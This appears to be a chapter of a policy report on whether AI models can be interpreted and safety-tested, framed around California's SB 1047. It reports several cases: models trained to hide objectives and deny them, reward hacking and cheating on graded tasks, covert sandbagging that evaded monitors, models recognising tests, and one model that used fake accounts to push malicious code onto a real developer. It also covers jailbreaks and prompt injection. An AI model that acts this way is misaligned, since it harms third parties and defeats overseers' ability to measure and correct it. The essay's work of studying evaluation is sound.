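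In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a toy language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. They published results for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on May 21, 2024, the day California's Senate passed SB 1047. Their largest dictionary of features had 34 million entries and was still incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

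Researchers use attribution graphs to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which finding features alone does not do. These graphs estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one from the safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Testers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It had worked out the sum while reading the question and mostly ignored the tool. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output, but a feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, had more influence on the answer.

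Newer methods translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations *h* and writes a short description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average squared error between *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*, so a description scores better the more it reveals about *h*. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

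FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average list of activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This score does not reward a description for being true or even readable. The researchers keep the text readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

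They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the descriptions indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse instead, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model's own. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

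The method has also helped find a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language well before the model used it, as though the user were secretly a native speaker of it. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

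However, the descriptions often contain false statements, and further training did not make these less frequent. Some mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. They put more trust in themes that recur across several words, and look for confirmation from other methods. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method is also impractical to use on all of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every list of activations.

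### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite mistake in 2023. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the firm asserted that although supporters of AI safety rules often mention the black-box nature of models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It repeated the claim in a letter to President Biden that November. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and the programmer John Carmack.

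The claim was false. The work on the 512-neuron toy model, which appeared about a month before the letter to Biden, was among the best results in the field. By June 2024, Carmack had said he did not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had conceded the claim was wrong.

The firm used the claim to defend open-source models against new rules. Opponents of regulation could argue either that researchers had solved the black-box problem, which would remove one reason for safety rules, or that the problem made testing meaningless, which would make the rules pointless. The two arguments are incompatible, so a legislator who heard both had good reason to ask for evidence.

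### The state of interpretability in December 2026

Researchers can now explain many particular things that a model does, but they still can't fully explain any frontier model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, so over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

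Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it can measure progress. Two of the largest groups in the field therefore no longer treat complete understanding as their immediate goal, though they expect partial understanding to be useful.

Some recent results support that expectation. In September 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is graded. Goodfire built detectors that look for this signal as the model runs. A month later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to identify the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, though they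 asked readers to treat it as preliminary.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more hopeful that models can be fully understood. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly, without training a second network to untangle them. They would still have to work out how the neurons together produce a decision, and whether any unusual input would change it.

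### Trusting a test without an explanation

A test that reveals a danger can be trusted even if nobody can explain how the model works. If a model breaks into a practice computer network, it can break into networks of that kind, and no theory of its internals could overturn that result. This contradicts the weaker step of the black-box argument, the claim that nobody can trust a test without such an explanation.

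The claim is more plausible when the model did nothing dangerous in testing and the developer wants to infer that it won't. But medicine relies on inferences of this kind. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane didn't discover how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show with well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but not to explain why.

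Such studies work because researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so that apart from the treatment the groups differ only by chance. Researchers can then use statistics to bound the likely error in the result. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such patients, even if they don't know how the drug works.

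Understanding how something works doesn't replace testing it. Merck designed the painkiller Vioxx to block one well-studied enzyme. The company withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Patients in a trial have to resemble the patients who will later take the drug, and researchers hide who received the placebo because people behave differently when they know. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one test of destructive behaviour in coding, Anthropic found signs of such recognition in the translated activations 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned it in its output. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1 percent. Passing a test that the model can recognise is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary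 use.

Testing a model also differs from testing a drug because users deliberately look for ways to make the model fail. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that testers can find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. He thinks that looking inside models might one day allow developers to block all jailbreaks systematically. Until then, a thousand ordinary prompts without a failure are little evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker.

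These are reasons to improve the tests and to examine activations as well as outputs. Lindsey argues that the need is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. A developer that relied only on outputs and written reasoning would therefore be using a method that its own researchers expect to become less reliable.

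### Experiments with hidden objectives

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a blind experiment testing whether people could find a bad objective that a model had been trained to hide. Developers often use an automated grader, called a reward model, to score answers during fine-tuning. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when it made the answers worse.

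Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model that was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

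Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. This counts against the claim that nobody can test an opaque model, since nobody could fully explain how this one worked. But success depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents, and another model's training data might contain no such documents.

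Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI agent. Without the training data, the agent found the hidden objective less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When it could also read the translated activations, its success rate rose to between 12 and 15 percent. Even at that rate, a single audit that found nothing would give a developer almost no assurance that the model had no hidden objective.

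Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to teach the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

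| What the agent could use | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied passages of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied opening words that the model must continue as its reply | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations adjusted to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

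The best methods used another model to generate many unusual prompts and gave the agent all the results, without examining the tested model's internals. Adjusting activations to make the models more honest worsened results, because the models then often admitted to faults they did not have. Other internal tools helped with some models. On the set of models that was easiest to investigate, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent.

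Results varied widely with the training method. The agent had the most difficulty with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been penalised for confessing to it. Its success rate with these models averaged only 22.2 percent across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which training method best resembles how a real problem would arise. Deliberate fine-tuning on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually, but a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

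An audit with a success rate of 58 percent can't certify a model, but it provides evidence. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, and a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a hidden behaviour. A clean result would lower that chance to about 4.5 percent. The real reduction depends on the rate of false alarms, which this experiment could not measure because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

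Behavioural tests have done worse at detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and others in which investigators who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify the sandbagging models. This matters for laws like SB 1047 because capability tests are supposed to reveal the most a model can do. The black-box argument is most persuasive here, and a developer would have good reason to use evidence from inside the model or to fine-tune it until it showed its full ability.

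### Undecidability

A more mathematical form of the objection relies on Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. This form is more common in academic writing about AI than in letters to legislators. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

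No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print instructions for a nerve agent. Suppose one could. For any program *P*, we could write a second program that runs *P* silently and then prints the instructions. It would print them only if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell us whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

If safety is a property of what a model computes, Rice's theorem implies that any checker will fail to give a correct answer for some programs. But a developer has to assess one particular model, and a checker can still succeed on some programs while giving up on others. In 2003, for example, an analysis tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of a large class of errors, including division by zero.

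A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output is also finite, so a tester could in principle try every input. This is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 fragments each. The obstacle is time and computing power, and researchers can work around it by sampling prompts or by proving facts about large groups of prompts at once. An agent that can run programs and store unlimited notes is closer to the general case in the theorem, although a developer can limit its memory and running time.

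SB 1047 required developers to assess risk, not to give a perfect yes-or-no answer. Risk depends partly on facts outside the program, such as how much help a criminal could get elsewhere, and Rice's theorem does not cover how well a developer can estimate those facts.

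## What tests of dangerous capabilities can and cannot show

SB 1047 made a developer's duties depend on what its tests found, so discrediting the tests would have discredited the bill. The university researchers who signed the August 2024 statement against the bill came closest to trying. They called capability assessment unscientific and, in a passage that CalChamber relayed to its members, dismissed the bill's public benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". House Science Committee Democrats were milder, writing to the Speaker of California's Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped".

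In his letter *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng complained that developers would have to certify harms about which even leading researchers were unsure. His complaint was about what developers would have to conclude from the tests. He evidently thought tests were worth running, since he said he would welcome more investment in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

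People who ran evaluations agreed that the field was young. In January 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an essay titled *We Need a Science of Evals*. In the same month, OpenAI published a randomised experiment on biological threats. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about the steps in creating such a threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was scientific in the ordinary sense, with random assignment and a control group, but it was too small to support firm conclusions.

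Supporters of the bill did not want to wait for better methods. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that because the bill prescribed no particular evaluation method, liability would push developers to improve their methods and keep them up to date. This reasonably answers the objection that testing methods are immature, but it also means that each developer would have chosen the tests by which others judged it.

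### From a threat scenario to a decision

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. For a biological weapon, testers might imagine someone with a science degree but little laboratory experience. The scenario determines which abilities matter. If the person's main obstacle is that cell cultures keep dying, a model that can diagnose the problem from a description would help them much more than one that can only recite a textbook.

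The testers then choose harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps, because nobody can ask a model to help make a real pathogen. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several from OpenAI's latest tests. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.) In one, a company called Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its first results. In another, called Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But 21 results are few, and OpenAI describes the test as exploratory.

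Elicitation comes next, and outside testers depend on the developer for it. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer restrictions), the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding tools. A tester who has only the public chatbot may be measuring how well the model refuses rather than what it can do.

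A score on these tasks still does not show how much the model improves a criminal's chances of success. Researchers therefore compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet, and call the difference uplift. SB 1047 relied on a similar comparison. Russell and colleagues pointed out that a developer would not have been liable under the bill if a search engine or a weak model could have contributed just as much to the harm.

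Suppose that a fraction *p*₀ of people succeed without the model and *p*₁ succeed with it. Researchers often report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. If *N* people try, the expected number of extra successes is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

and the two measures can give different impressions. A rise from 1 to 3 percent triples the success rate and adds two successes for every 100 attempts. A rise from 40 to 60 percent multiplies the rate by only 1.5 but adds 20. Testers can estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁. They have to get *N* from intelligence agencies and criminologists, whose estimates are very uncertain. This is part of what Ng meant, since even a perfect test of a model would not reveal how many people want to misuse it.

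The last two steps are to set a threshold and make a decision. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It had judged that the risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied participants' scores by 2.8 or less, and that a multiple of 5 or more would add significant risk. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. That was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

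The charge of being unscientific is strongest against thresholds. Anthropic derived its two limits from a simple model of expected harm, and different assumptions would have given different limits. Well-informed experts can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that models speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR had access to extensive private data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

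The case of Opus 4 also helps show where the critics' claim applies. Anthropic could not have made the finding that the February draft of SB 1047 required for an exemption, because it could not rule out a hazardous capability. It could still have released the model under that draft with reasonable safeguards, provided no unreasonable risk remained, and its tests were good enough for it to know which route to take.

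### The joint tests of late 2024

Within three months of Newsom's veto, two government bodies, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, had published results of the kind of testing that the bill's critics doubted. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release. Both reports said that the testers had limited time and resources, and that more of either might have changed their conclusions.

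The institutes compared each model with other leading models of the time, which they called "reference models". In most of their cybersecurity tasks, the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report published | November 19, 2024 | December 18, 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development |
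| US institute: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% solved (best reference model: 35%) | 45% solved (best reference model: 35%) |
| UK institute: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% solved (best reference model: 29%) | 36% solved (best reference model: 46%) |

OpenAI's o1 beat every reference model on the US challenges but trailed the best of them on the UK ones. The institutes used different tasks and different software to run the model, and either could explain the different results. With samples this small, rankings can also depend on a single challenge. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 US challenges (32.5 percent), and the best reference model solved 14.

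The clearest finding was that the US institute got past Sonnet's built-in refusals in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks. The institute needed no special access or new science to discover this, and no later test could have reversed it.

Governments were therefore able to test frontier models before release in late 2024, quickly enough that both models came out on the developers' schedules. Lofgren and others who called the science immature could also have cited these reports, which present their findings as preliminary and do not certify either model as safe. But the reports contradict the stronger claim that assessing capabilities was a pretence.

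### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can also do well on biology tests without helping anyone in a laboratory. In 2025 Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22.1 percent of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly.

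Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) then tested whether such knowledge carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together model a way of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

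Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the core of the workflow, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with a chatbot and 55.3 percent without. If chatbots made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

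The trial is good evidence that test scores overstate what a novice could do with a chatbot in 2025, but weaker evidence that chatbots gave no help. So few people finished in either group that a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of completion rates, which means a model that nearly tripled the number of successful novices could have produced this result. The trial also required a laboratory and a summer of work, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared in February 2026.

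### Why absence is harder to show

A model has a dangerous capability if there is some way to get it to do the dangerous thing, so one example proves that the capability exists. Proving that a model lacks the capability would require ruling out every prompt, tool and amount of further training, and testers can try only some of them.

A test in the summer of 2026 produced such an example by accident. The UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a practice break-in with internet access switched on and its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model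 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

One such run would have shown that the model could do this and sometimes would. The 34 runs without this behavior help only to estimate its frequency, which is probably between about 11 and 35 percent for repeats of the same test. That estimate does not cover how often the model would do it in ordinary use, with its safeguards on.

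Positive results can be wrong as well. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Breaking into the grading system is also a capability, though not the one being tested. METR found that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. But testers can read the record of a success to see whether the model solved the problem or cheated, while the record of a failure shows only that this attempt did not work.

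Testers can sometimes infer with some confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If it fails the easy steps of a task by a wide margin, even after weeks of elicitation, it very probably cannot do the hard ones. The February draft of SB 1047 relied on this kind of inference when it let developers clear weaker models by their benchmark scores. The inference gets weaker as models approach the threshold of dangerous capability, and some have now passed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems without human direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI research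 are also becoming harder to measure.

### What clean trials prove

For failures that occur at random, statistics gives a limit on how much a clean test proves. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, where a failure might be giving real help with a weapon. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident of an upper limit on *p*, set this chance to 5 percent:

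(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 3,000. To show with the same confidence that 10 million uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials.

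The trials also have to be independent. A developer that tries 100 prompts 100 times each has run 10,000 trials, but if the model's response depends mostly on the prompt, those trials provide little more information than 100 would. The limit is then closer to 3 percent than to 0.03 percent.

The formula also holds only if the trials resemble later use, but attackers do not choose prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusals. A test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and publish it, and it may then work close to 100 percent of the time for people who copy it.

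Developers have adapted their tests to attackers who try repeatedly. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports how often the model withstands every one of *n* attacks in a row, where each attacker can study the model's replies and adjust. In tests of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate, and about 330 at the new one. The improvement is large, but an attacker could use a program to make 330 attempts in an afternoon unless the developer noticed and blocked the account.

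These limits do not make it impossible to comply with a law that requires reasonable care. Engineers accept similar limits when they test brakes or aircraft parts. But the limits do mean that a clean result does not show a model is safe. A few days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a clarification about its own alignment tests, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

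### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic does not hold if the model behaves differently during testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, said that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often told test settings apart from real use and found loopholes in the tests. The report also warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

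The trend continued through the year. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Evaluation awareness means that the model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

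These signs probably understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can look for unwritten recognition in a model's activations, as Anthropic has done, but those methods also miss some cases. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. It does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model must reason this way to evade its monitors deliberately.

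A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and some early evidence suggests that it can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that put two Anthropic models in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the researcher added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one environment, and the added line was much blunter than the hints a model would find in a normal test. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make the results very misleading when a model recognised a test.

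The effect on the earlier formula is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* trials carry any information about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 90 percent of 10,000 tests, the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 failures in 10 million uses that the model takes to be real. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit, and running more of the same kind does not help. Nobody has a good measurement of *r* for any frontier model.

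When Anthropic and the AI Security Institute investigated the same incident, models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations are consistent with the good test results, but they predict different behavior outside the test.

### Misuse

Tests are more reliable when the danger is that a person will misuse the model. That person wants the model's best performance, so testers can learn much of what they need by trying to elicit it. If a model finds a new security flaw during a test, it has that capability even if it detects that it is being tested. Results in cybersecurity are now clear enough that developers act on them. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at its Critical level for cybersecurity and at the lower High level for biology and chemistry,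 and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

A model that recognizes a capabilities test can still spoil it by sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, researchers told the model to sandbag, and their monitors failed to detect it. The news site Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Because OpenAI got this result mostly by telling the model to evade detection, it does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to. But it makes any low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. For this reason, Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging when GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, though he generally doubted that the models belonged in the Critical category for biology. Testers can reduce the uncertainty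 by fine-tuning the model on the task.

Ng's claim is therefore partly right. Researchers did not know in 2024, and still do not know, how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, because that depends on how many people would try to cause one and how well the safeguards would work. But under the bill, developers would have had to identify the harms a model might *reasonably* cause or enable. They could have done so by naming the plausible threats, reporting how the model performed on tasks related to each, and stating how uncertain the results were. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish analyses of that kind. Signing one under penalty of perjury would have made a careful developer nervous, but perjury requires stating something one knows or believes to be false, so an honest estimate that later proves wrong is not perjury.

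### Misalignment

The evidence is much weaker when the danger comes from a model acting on its own, which SB 1047's definition of critical harms also covered. To assess this danger, a tester has to know what the model tends to do when nobody is checking. Pushing for its best performance does not reveal that, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only while being tested.

Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, wrote of its own results, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that because of the higher rates of evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmarks, but outsiders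 can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. The objection that the science is underdeveloped was fair for this kind of test in 2024 and still is.

In its August report, Anthropic tried to argue from many kinds of evidence. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knew of would do little harm, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also expected its safeguards to stop most of the remaining dangers. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

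In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring looked weaker to them than it did from the public evidence.

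Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Readers have some reason to trust the rest of the review because Anthropic let this criticism appear, but they cannot know how it would have handled a harsher verdict.

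The reviewers' main reason for agreeing will also stop being true. If a model is safe mostly because it could not carry out a catastrophe, the developer has to keep showing that it lacks the necessary abilities, including any it might conceal, even though the model improves every few months and may be able to detect tests. The developer could still meet a duty of reasonable care by testing seriously, reporting the gaps and limiting what the model can do unsupervised, but it could not honestly tell California today, or have told it in 2024, that its tests ruled out a catastrophe.

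## Whether danger can be judged before a model is trained

Even a finished model is hard to test for danger. In March 2024, opponents of SB 1047 objected that the bill required developers to judge a model's danger before training began, when there was no model to test. That reading has to be checked against the bill's wording. A developer's ability to meet such a requirement would have depended on how well anyone can forecast what a model will be able to do.

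### The objection

Chamber of Progress (2024) was the first to object, in a March 11 letter about the bill's February text, that a positive safety determination "appears effectively impossible" because developers had to do all the work before training. On March 26, CalChamber and seven other business associations presented this as a catch-22: developers needed a trained model to make the determination, so the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

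The AI Alliance made a milder complaint after the April amendments. It recognised that developers who made the determination would get an exemption, but predicted that few models, if any, would qualify, partly because it considered making the determination before training "technically impracticable".

### What the March draft allowed

The catch-22 rests on a misreading. The draft told a developer to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". A developer that looked into the question and concluded that it could not had complied. What happened next depended on its answer and on the risk that remained:

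1. If the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability in advance, it certified this and trained the model free of most other duties.
2. If it could not, it trained the model under safeguards and tested it afterwards. It could make the determination at that point or, failing that, release the model with reasonable safeguards.
3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these precautions, it could not start training.

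Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out for a hearing on April 2 that the coalition had left out the option of training under safeguards. Three days later, CalChamber (2024) still told its members that the bill required developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training".

The staff's reply was also incomplete. They wrote that the bill "does not require the cessation of development and training" when a developer cannot make the determination, but their summary of the bill lists a duty not to start training if an unreasonable risk remains. A developer following this rule would have had to judge the risk of capabilities nobody had yet observed. The coalition could have based a better objection on this clause, but did not mention it.

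### The bar on training

It is unclear how much foresight the clause required. It concerned risk rather than capability, and only the risk that remained after other precautions, so good security helped the developer comply. Few people can use a model during training, so the main dangers at that stage are that someone steals the weights or that the model itself does harm. The clause covered harm by "the covered model itself", words missing from the separate ban on release. But it also covered models derived from the original, which other people usually make after release, so a cautious lawyer might have advised a developer to forecast everything that could happen to the model later.

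Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, defended most of the bill in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), but thought this clause made less sense than the other rules. He wrote that a developer can test a model after training, while the clause seemed to expect the developer to know something beforehand. He wondered whether it was a catch-all for blaming developers if anything went wrong, and agreed that legislators should clarify it.

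They did not do so at first. The April text, which made the determination optional, kept the bar on training word for word.

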